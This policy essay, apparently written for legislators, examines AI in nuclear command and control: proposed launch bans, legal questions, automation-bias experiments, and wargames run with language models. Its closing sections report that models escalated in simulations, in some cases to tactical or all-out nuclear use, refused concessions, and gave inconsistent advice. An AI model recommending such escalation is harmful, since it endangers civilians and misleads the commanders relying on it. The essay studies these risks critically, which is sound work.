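Shanahan returned to the subject at the National Press Club in September 2026, saying that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions and increasingly acting on people's behalf (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). He distinguishes automation bias, in which people put too much confidence in a machine's output, from "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious. The phrase suggests that people could rely on AI for so much of their understanding of a crisis that they would have nothing else to check its output against.

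The Pentagon is already seeking AI software to reduce confusion in missile defense, Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. These programs are for shooting missiles down, but their operators and nuclear warning officers both need to know what has been launched and where it is going, and some missile-defense radars already contribute to nuclear warning. A rule limited to "nuclear command, control and communications" might therefore not cover the software that first identifies a launch.

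Civilian specialists have similar fears. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Paul Slovic approaches the problem as a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, rather than as a general who ran AI programs. Agreement between people with such different backgrounds makes the mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't show how often it would occur. Shanahan concedes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. He is also wary of the opposite mistake, in which officers dismiss a machine's correct warning because they prefer their gut instinct.

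If every tool that shapes belief is relevant, as he argues, Congress would have to examine much of the intelligence system, and reviewers could spend years on programs that never affect a nuclear decision. He also makes a narrower proposal, which would require people to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. That seems practical, but analysts can disclose only the AI they know about. In the invented case, the image labels came from another office, so the analyst may not have known that AI was involved.

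If Shanahan is right, a committee should hear from image analysts, the engineers who connect surveillance networks, and conventional commanders whose reports reach nuclear headquarters, as well as from Strategic Command. The congressional intelligence committees oversee many of these tools, so their staff would have to take part. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to start the studies, with help from companies and universities. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, has begun some of the necessary training by taking mid-career national security professionals to the Bay Area for a week. Its nuclear policy associate, Murphy, calls in *Two Black Boxes* for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's subjects.

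### The deterrence case against a ban

Some people with long operational experience oppose even a narrow ban on AI launches. Curtis McGiffin spent almost three decades as a nuclear operator, and Adam Lowther worked on nuclear issues as an Air Force civil servant. In their 19FortyFive article, *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*, they criticize the bill that Senator Markey and Representative Lieu championed.

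They argue that an enemy who can't predict the American response must plan for the worst, so Washington shouldn't announce what it will never do. Their example is Perimetr, the Soviet semi-automated launch system, which they say led American planners to shift their aim away from Soviet leaders. They argue that hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time for a decision, so a president might need to decide before a crisis how to respond to particular attacks, and leave software to carry out the choice. They compare this to an advance medical directive, in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak. They doubt that Russia or China would copy an American ban, and think that passing one would give up something Washington could trade in negotiations.

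Part of this case argues against a broader law than the one they describe. The bill, as they quote it, bars funds for a launch "by an automated system without meaningful human control". The Pentagon could still use machine learning to process warnings faster. The bill would stop software from carrying out a standing order to launch, and there is real disagreement about that.

The main weakness of the medical comparison is that a doctor examines the patient before following a directive. Software with a standing order would have to determine on its own that an attack had happened and that the president couldn't respond, and a mistake would kill people who had never consented to the order. The United States already prepares for the loss of its leaders by relying on other people. According to Hays, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centers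 fail, under secret rules for passing on authority. If a report of an attack were false, that officer might notice that no city had been hit.

McGiffin and Lowther also call the submarine fleet vulnerable, which would strengthen the case for an automatic response. Hays considers submarines the most survivable part of the force, though hard to reach by radio in wartime. If he is right, better communications would strengthen deterrence more than automated decisions would. Few experts object to using AI in communications.

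Their point about uncertainty is harder to answer. Fear of an automatic response may well deter an attack, but it may also lead a rival to automate its own forces, and nobody has good evidence of which effect is larger. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that states would assume the worst about one another's systems. Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden shows that China will at least state the principle of human control, though outsiders can't verify that it follows it. Russia has given the critics less reason to change their minds than China has.

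People outside the armed forces also disagree about the wider use of AI in nuclear decisions. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, Sarah Mineiro, the head of a private firm, argued for relying more on AI to improve decisions in NC3, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued against. Scharre does not oppose the technology outright, however. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits a 2024 article in which the two saw both opportunities and risks.

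### How independent is military advice?

McGiffin and Shanahan each had about three decades or more of service when they reached very different views of automation, so a legislator can't settle the matter by deferring to experience. Military witnesses have a clear advantage over AI companies because they don't sell models, but their independence also depends on their careers and access.

Serving commanders answer to the secretary of defense and the president. At confirmation hearings, senators routinely ask nominees to promise to give their personal views even when these differ from the administration's, and some officers have suffered for keeping that promise. Still, a commander who has publicly called AI integral to his mission would find it awkward to tell Congress that an AI program doesn't work. He is also asking Congress for money. In the same statement to the Senate, Cotton gave expert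 evidence about AI and requested the staff and computers to use it.

Retired officers can speak more freely, but many keep professional ties to the field. Shanahan is a consultant and think-tank fellow, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026), which doesn't list his clients. Rick Evans, a retired Air Force major general, directs a research institute in Nebraska that works for Strategic Command. In *NSRI Executive Director Statement Regarding USSTRATCOM Change of Command* (2025), he congratulates the new commander and praises the old one, as the head of any such institute would. A committee that wanted a critic of the command's AI plans would probably choose someone else, though the statement isn't evidence of bias. Civilian officials face similar limits. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, had moved to Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design nuclear weapons,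 when he appeared in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He began by saying he spoke only for himself.

These ties deserve disclosure, but they are a poor guide to an expert's opinions. Shanahan founded the Pentagon's AI center and led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to surveillance images. He is now among the most prominent people warning about AI near nuclear weapons. Criticism of a technology is more persuasive when it comes from an expert who built his career on it.

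Secrecy is a greater obstacle than employment. A retired officer may remember how a warning program behaved but can't publish the details, and outsiders who doubt the account can't check it. Congress has sometimes benefited from outside review. After the Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons in the late 2000s, a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, studied the failures, and the service created a new command for its nuclear forces. But that review came only after the mistakes had become a public embarrassment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews with AI in mind, before an accident forces them to.

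### The fires that planners left out

Officers with no personal stake can still miss something large if their organization has never learned to measure it. Using declassified documents and interviews, Stanford scholar Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that, for more than half a century, American war planners calculated the blast damage nuclear weapons would cause but left out the fire damage.

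The planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires, because fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. Eden traces the omission of fire to how American airmen understood bombing before the atomic bomb. Their doctrine was to destroy particular factories and bridges with explosives, so their analysts learned to predict how structures respond to blast pressure. The airmen did burn Japanese cities in 1945, with advice from fire-protection engineers, but that expertise never became established in the organization that planned nuclear war.

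After 1945, the blast specialists applied their methods to nuclear weapons. They measured pressure in nuclear tests, worked out how much each type of building could withstand, and turned the results into procedures that a new planner could follow. This was good science, but its success hid the neglect of fire damage. Planners had a reliable method for blast and none for fire, so using only the blast method seemed responsible. But they had no method for fire partly because the government had spent so little on finding one. Eden uses the term "organizational frame" for this shared sense of what the problem is and what would count as a solution.

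By Eden's account, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon would start a mass fire covering everything within roughly 3.5 to 4.6 miles. Planners who counted only blast would underestimate the damage and conclude that they needed more weapons, or bigger ones, to destroy the same targets. They would also give a president too low an estimate of the deaths from a strike.

In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues used Pentagon funding to develop a way to predict fire damage. Planners nearly adopted it in the early 1990s.

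Defenders of the planners have a serious technical argument, which is that fire damage is hard to predict. It depends on haze, rain, season and the contents of buildings, and the blast wave may blow out some of the flames that the flash started. In 1945 a firestorm developed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, although the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful. The difference in terrain is one likely reason. A planner who must guarantee that a target is destroyed might therefore sensibly count only the blast damage. Fire also hardly matters when the target is a missile silo.

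Brode and Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, thought fire from modern weapons was more predictable than this. A weapon many times larger than those of 1945 would ignite such a wide area at once that the rising heat would draw in hurricane-force winds, and ordinary weather would matter much less. No such weapon has exploded over a modern city, so both sides rely on models and a few wartime fires.

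Eden's account of the organization holds up despite some of this uncertainty. Blast was also hard to predict at first, and the government paid for research until planners could use the results. Planners could have given presidents a range of estimates for fire damage, but they left fire damage out. If the skeptics are right about the physics, though, some of what Eden attributes to an organizational frame was reasonable caution. Her case is strongest for estimates of deaths in cities, where leaving out an uncertain effect amounts to assuming it is zero.

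Warning organizations could repeat the mistake with AI. They have measured missed launches, detection times and equipment failures for decades, and a new model might do well on all three. They have much less practice measuring whether one model makes linked errors on data from two sensors, or whether an officer who has seen the model's assessment still judges independently. A committee could therefore ask a commander which of the model's possible errors the staff cannot measure, and what it would take to measure them.

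## What do lawyers add to the text of a rule?

Even when lawmakers agree that a person should decide on nuclear use, small differences in a rule's wording determine which software it covers. Four American texts illustrate this. Congress has enacted one, Section 1638. The other three are proposals: the 2023 Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, the launch ban in the Senate committee's 2026 defense draft, and Senator Gillibrand's bill.

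Suppose officers report an incoming attack and the president has four minutes to respond. Planners wrote three strike options in peacetime. Software ranks them using the latest data, and a screen shows the ranking but not the reasons for it. The president picks the top-ranked option, and missile crews carry out the order by hand.

| Text | Central words | Whom it addresses | Does this case breach it? |
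|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | "positive human actions" | Nobody in particular | No |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act | "meaningful human control" | Anyone spending federal money | Probably not |
| Senate committee draft | "decision to initiate" | The secretary of defense | Probably not |
| Gillibrand's bill | "selection of targets" | The Department of Defense | Arguably yes |

### Reading the four texts

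In Section 1638, the U.S. Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Those actions come after the decision, when crews check the message and turn their keys, as the crews in the example did. The policy statement doesn't cover how the president reached the decision. Because Congress wrote "should", a court would have little to enforce even if software had turned the keys.

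*Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) reports that the funding ban in the Block Nuclear Launch Act also covers selecting or engaging targets for a launch. But the ban applies only to autonomous weapons systems, and a program that ranks options on a screen is probably not one. If the ban did apply, the dispute would be over whether the president's control was "meaningful". The president chose the target and the moment and was free to refuse, which looks like control. A critic would answer that four minutes with an unexplained ranking gave the president no basis for judgment.

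Under the Senate committee's ban in *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the secretary may not use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The word "for" can be read narrowly, to bar software from making the decision, or broadly, to bar anyone from using software in making it, which would make the ranking illegal.

The narrow reading would probably prevail, because the same section begins with a policy of maximizing the use of AI, and the broad reading would outlaw many existing aids to warning and planning. The committee also left out Gillibrand's targeting ban, as the Arms Control Association noted. But supporters of the broad reading could point out that the draft defines a "decision to engage" as a determination by a human official. If only humans can make decisions, they could argue, a ban on software making one would have no effect unless it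 covered something more. A court might not apply that definition to a different phrase, though. The drafters could settle the matter by writing "to make or recommend the decision" or "to make but not to recommend" it.

Gillibrand's bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, prohibits using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". Each strike option is a set of targets, so software that ranks the options helps select targets. Of the four texts, this one best supports the argument that the president's staff broke the law.

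Section 4 of the bill favors the opposite reading. It lets AI support "prioritization" and "recommendations" as long as AI doesn't replace accountable human judgment, and a ranking is a prioritization. Section 3 lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review, but Section 6 forbids both. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress wouldn't set up an approval process for something it had banned. An opponent would point out that the "may not" in Section 6 has no exception for approved systems. The two sections would be consistent if one covered software that helps with a selection and the other covered software that makes it, but the drafters used nearly the same words in both.

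Some less prominent requirements in Gillibrand's bill might cover this case more reliably. The person accountable for a decision must have training in how the software fails, and enough information to understand the basis of its important outputs. A president who had never practiced with the program and saw no explanation for its ranking would seem to lack both. But the drafters softened these duties with the phrases "as appropriate" and "to the extent technically feasible".

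If the president issues a standing order in advance and software carries it out, as McGiffin and Lowther propose, the government could argue that the president had already decided to launch, so the Senate committee's ban didn't apply. Gillibrand's bill covers this case directly because it prohibits using AI to execute a launch. Section 1638 also opposes this use of AI, but only as a policy. A committee that wants to forbid such an order should therefore mention executing a launch as well as deciding on one.

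In other respects the Senate committee wrote the more careful ban. It covers "autonomy" as well as AI, and defines autonomy to include automatic action, so a rule-based system like the Soviet Perimetr would fall under it. The committee started from a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which mentions only the launch of a weapon. The committee added detonation. Aircrews drop nuclear bombs rather than launch them in the ordinary sense, so a ban that mentioned only launch might not cover them.

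The phrase "informing and executing" best fits the three-options case, though none of these texts contains it. General Cotton used it in his promise to the Senate, and Deeks and Waxman report that the US government had put it in a proposed declaration in February 2023. Ranking the options informs the decision, so under this wording a person would have to control that step too.

### Ways around the launch ban

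The provisions that follow a prohibition can greatly weaken it. In the Coons-Reed bill, the definitions come right after the provision on an annual report. The U.S. Senate committee's version has two subsections between them, one on scope and one on interpretation, and both could weaken the launch ban.

The subsection on scope limits the section's "requirements" to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports certain steps in lethal targeting, including the decision to engage. Software that decides on a nuclear launch and tells human crews to carry it out may not be an autonomous weapon, because people still have to act before anything is fired. It may not support a decision to engage either, because the draft defines that as a human's decision and no human made one. The nuclear ban could therefore miss the software it most obviously targets. It might still apply, because courts resist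 readings that defeat a law's purpose and a prohibition may not count as a "requirement". But the drafters could remove the doubt by exempting the ban from the limits on scope.

Under the subsection on interpretation, nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a national security crisis or war. A nuclear launch would almost certainly happen in such a crisis, so the government could claim that the ban no longer applies then, although the Pentagon can deploy a system without using it for the one forbidden purpose. The committee also describes the whole section as temporary, lasting until the technology needs less direct oversight, but doesn't name anyone to judge when that has happened.

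The ban also applies only to the secretary, although it is the president who has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Leaving out the president may not matter much in practice, because the secretary's department would build and run any launch software. The committee may have done so to avoid a constitutional fight.

### May Congress limit the commander in chief?

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to create the armed forces, fund them and write rules for them. It doesn't say which branch prevails when a rule about weapons restricts how the president fights.

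The president's argument for delegating decisions to a machine is strongest when an attack is under way. Deeks and Waxman, law professors who have both held national security posts in government, find its basis in opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 1996 the office wrote that the president alone chooses who exercises command in military operations. In 1981 it wrote that a president may make arrangements in advance so that the chain of command can "function swiftly and effectively in time of crisis". If a president may choose which officer acts when there are only minutes to act, perhaps he may choose a machine. A president defending the country under his own constitutional powers also has a better claim to delegate than one acting under a statute, because Congress can attach conditions to the powers it grants.

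The argument is weak where it moves from officers to machines. An officer can refuse an unlawful order and can face a court-martial for obeying it. Deeks and Waxman quote Justice Department opinions that concern people, and say only that "perhaps" the same logic extends to software.

Congress's strongest argument is its control over which weapons exist. If it can refuse to buy a missile, it can buy one on the condition that the missile cannot launch itself. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission, though the president could order their transfer to the military. There is much less precedent for restricting how a president uses a weapon the military already has. Deeks and Waxman found one example, a law on anti-personnel mines, which Congress repealed before the law changed anything.

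They therefore think a ban on developing an automatic launch system would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on using one. The nuclear clauses in all three proposals restrict use, but Gillibrand's bill separately forbids developing most autonomous weapons, which would cover a missile system that chose its own targets and fired. Her targeting clause, which best covers the three-options case, is probably the hardest to defend, because choosing targets is close to the tactical judgment that presidents claim as their own.

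Deeks and Waxman expect that a president could sign such a ban and attach a statement promising to apply it only as far as his powers as commander in chief allow. Government lawyers would then decide what the ban meant, probably in secret. A court might never decide the question.

In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill proposes that Congress regulate how the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Congress already does this for covert action and foreign surveillance, and Rudesill argues that those laws and Supreme Court decisions since 2001 have strengthened its claim to legislate on nuclear use. Under his draft statute, a president facing an imminent or actual nuclear attack could act at once. In any other case, officials would use the available time to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options, and nuclear use would be acceptable only if other weapons were insufficient.

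In the three-options case, Rudesill's law would do little about the ranking if missiles were already on their way. Otherwise, the president's lawyers would have to explain why he took only four minutes. Rudesill wants the rule in a statute because presidents can waive procedures they set for themselves. He acknowledges the main objection, that deterrence depends on a fast response, so any change to the system needs a good justification.

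### What the law of armed conflict requires

Even if Congress wrote no new rule, international law would restrict the president's choice. Attackers must aim at military targets. They must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and they may not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States accepts that these principles apply to nuclear weapons and instructs its planners to follow them.

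None of this prohibits a commander from using software. But someone has to decide how much civilian harm a ranking program should accept for a given military gain, and that is a legal judgment even when an engineer enters it as a number. The program's estimate of harm may also be wrong. If it used the blast-only calculations that Lynn Eden studied, it would leave out deaths from fire and might rank first an option that would be unlawful under a fuller estimate. The duty to take precautions can also be a reason to use software. If a program predicted fallout more accurately than the old methods, a commander who ignored it would find it harder to claim that he had done everything feasible.

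Former heads of Strategic Command have said publicly that lawyers examine the standing strike options in advance, which lets a president choose lawfully in minutes. Most of that review would still apply if software only reordered the options, but if it changed the targets or wrote a new option during the crisis, it would offer the president something no lawyer had examined.

Weapons review is the formal legal check before a system enters service. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it, but Pentagon directives require similar reviews. The U.S. Senate draft would make these reviews a statutory requirement, with a preliminary legal review before formal development and an updated one before fielding.

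A traditional reviewer asks what a weapon does when used as intended. That works reasonably well for a bomb with a known blast, but a program that ranks options has no direct physical effect, and lawyers disagree about whether it is a weapon. The Senate draft is inconsistent on this point. It covers AI that supports a decision to engage, but it exempts "systems that are not weapon systems" from the review. It would also extend a system's approval to any "substantially similar variant". A retrained model might look like a minor variant to a purchasing official but rank the three options in a different order, so a reviewer would need test results from engineers before agreeing that it was similar to the original.

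Some lawyers think reviewing the software is beside the point because no nuclear strike could be lawful. They argue that nobody can confine fire, radiation and fallout to a military target, or stop the harm when the war ends. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that nuclear use would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether use would be lawful in extreme self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they considered nuclear use unlawful in every case.

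The nuclear-armed states that defend the legality of their weapons argue that whether a use is lawful depends on the target and the weapon. A small warhead used against warships far out at sea might kill few or no civilians. This is a serious reply to the claim that every use is unlawful, but it does little to defend a large strike near cities. In the three-options case, all the options might be unlawful, and the software would still rank one first. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the program can report that no option is acceptable.

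### Whose legal advice?

Military lawyers, called judge advocates, can hold the clearances needed to read the war plans. They know the rules of engagement and can ask an operator what the screen shows. They would be the most likely to notice that software had altered an option since the last legal review. But they depend on the department for promotion and can't publish what they find.

Academic lawyers can publish and set out a case that their own side would prefer to ignore, as Deeks and Waxman do. Secrecy limits them less than one might expect, since several have worked in government. Rudesill received comments from a retired head of Strategic Command and presented his work at a workshop the command hosted. He still concedes that the public record doesn't show exactly how a decision on nuclear use would unfold.

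The International Committee of the Red Cross has long experience with the law of armed conflict and advises governments on weapons reviews. It talks confidentially with armed forces, so it learns how rules work in practice. However, it has no access to nuclear plans, and it already doubts that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons lawfully and wants governments to ban them. A committee could rely on it to explain what a review should examine, but would need another adviser to make the best case for a lawful strike.

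Advocacy groups read bills quickly and closely. The Arms Control Association noticed the missing targeting ban within weeks. The Senate draft also keeps the Pentagon directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It adds "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as a commander's ability to understand, supervise and stop a system, but it requires the last two only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could weaken this requirement by building a system that nobody can interrupt. Advocates are good at finding such gaps, but they have less reason to point out when a ban they support is too broad.

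The judge advocates' main advantage is their access to the plans, but this is less useful to Congress if they are afraid to object. Since 2004, federal law has prohibited Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top military lawyers. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy. He said he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. That September, the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which left fewer for other work.

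Defenders of Hegseth's dismissals of military lawyers can reply that lawyers only advise the commanders who make the decisions, and that elected leaders may choose advisers they trust. The dismissals don't prove that any lawyer has changed their advice on nuclear plans, and outsiders couldn't tell if one had. But they give other lawyers a reason to hesitate before telling a president that the first option on the screen is illegal.

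The Senate draft would do little to reassure that lawyer. It refers to a department-wide review of the military legal system and would require annual reports on the findings. Its AI section would protect operators from reprisal if they report that a system is unreliable, but not the lawyers who review the system. It would also require those reviews to be coordinated with the department's general counsel, a political appointee, but doesn't mention judge advocates. Congress could also require a judge advocate's written opinion and have any disagreement with the general counsel sent to the armed services committees in classified form.

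## Who can test whether people stay in control?

A military lawyer can check whether a president was free to reject the option that software ranked first. Most of the proposed rules also assume an answer to whether a president would actually reject it, with four minutes to decide and no explanation of the ranking. That is a question about human behavior, which psychologists and political scientists can test by giving people a task and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. Other researchers stage simulated crises in which people or language models act for governments.

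### Too much trust and too little

Errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Operators habitually relied on the automatic settings (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

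Psychologists call the first mistake automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. With automation bias, a warning officer might report an attack because the software gives a false alarm (an error of commission) or overlook a real launch because the software gives no alert (an error of omission). Most rules on human control aim to prevent errors of commission, because legislators mainly fear a launch that nobody should have ordered.

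### Nine thousand people and an airplane

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an airplane and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the plane hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a suggestion from a "team member" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

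People changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

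If the same pattern holds for officers, a short course on AI could make them rely on it more. That would matter for Senator Gillibrand's bill, which requires training in how the software fails. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and didn't train anyone. Their result for people who know the most about AI is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

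Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, since the advice was often correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to defer to an adviser they believed was well tested. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with the most AI background made good use of the advice nearly 70% of the time, compared with about half for those with the least. For legislators, this suggests that training should be tested by what officers do with wrong advice, rather than by how much they have learned about AI.

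### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the airplane test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture.

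The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI contradicted a correct answer with bad advice, the cadets gave up their answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but concede they can't prove it. One reason for doubt is that neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who made these errors, so the cadets' better knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain their results. West Point may also attract people who are good at such tasks, since the cadets scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. One of the three researchers works at West Point, which has an interest in its training being the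 explanation.

The researchers found no such difference in algorithm aversion. Cadets and civilians both left their answers unchanged after correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This measure is hard to interpret because it may include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the AI had failed to report.

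### What officers say about AI

Surveys of military attitudes are easier to run than experiments. Paul Lushenko has surveyed members of the US military about trust in AI, and he and Robert Sparrow have surveyed cadets. Kahn and colleagues summarize the findings as trust in AI in theory and a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

The West Point cadets also gave mixed answers. They were more excited about AI than the civilians were, but also more worried about its dangers. Civilians were more likely to agree than disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by 7 points.

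The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but the two groups had almost the same overall trust scores (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). A survey showing that officers have a healthy skepticism of AI would therefore be weak evidence that they can catch its errors.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports another experiment that measured opinions and behavior separately. Researchers asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. Missile warning is very different from giving to charity because an officer often can't judge the facts without the machine, so this result is no reason to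 expect officers to be equally hard to influence.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

If software is going to advise on a crisis, legislators also need to know what it tends to recommend. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the test had five language models take turns running eight invented countries from three starting situations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the study had no human players for comparison.

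*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a war game. The researchers divided 214 experts into 48 teams and had them advise a US president during a standoff with Chinese boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams of experts in the same game.

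The models' choices broadly resembled the experts'. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were further from the experts. After a restrained first move, 73% to 86% of the simulated teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 65% of the human teams.

The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Their simulated advisers made short statements and mostly agreed with one another, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the decisions. These models could therefore have badly misled a planner who used them to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

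The researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so matching the experts' choices doesn't make a response correct. The game also had no nuclear options.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more advanced models in games where they could use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

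At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule simulating accidents escalated it to all-out war. (In a few footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

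Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight against other models. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, but a test without a deadline could make a model look safer than it would be during a missile warning.

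The rules of the game probably account for some of the violence. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won, so escalating could help a model win. Payne also described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

Payne's game had no human players, so nobody knows whether people would have behaved better in it. People do sometimes choose nuclear war in simulations. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran wargames with military officers, officials and academics from several countries, and gave some groups a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that, in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. The two games had different rules, so those figures can't show whether Payne's models were more dangerous than people.

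### The same question asked five times

A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives a less alarming picture of nuclear use. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each model each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, between 8% and 22% of the time.

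Both studies included GPT-5.2, so newer models alone don't explain the difference. In the benchmark, each model makes a single decision, with no opponent and nothing to win, while Payne's models made many decisions in a row under rules that rewarded force. The benchmark is therefore a useful check on Payne's findings, but to replicate them, researchers would have to run his game again, preferably with rules that also reward compromise.

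The benchmark's most useful result for a military buyer is that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. It recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others on 24% of the escalation questions. A staff officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it recommended nuclear use most often.

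The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of cases for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The benchmark has its own limits. Models had to choose from a short list that left out options such as private talks or a request for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison. Companies had released newer models by December 2026, and those might answer differently.

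### Playing a president and advising one

A model that plays a president makes the decision, while one used for decision support may only summarize a report. Payne doesn't propose letting models make nuclear decisions, and few others do.

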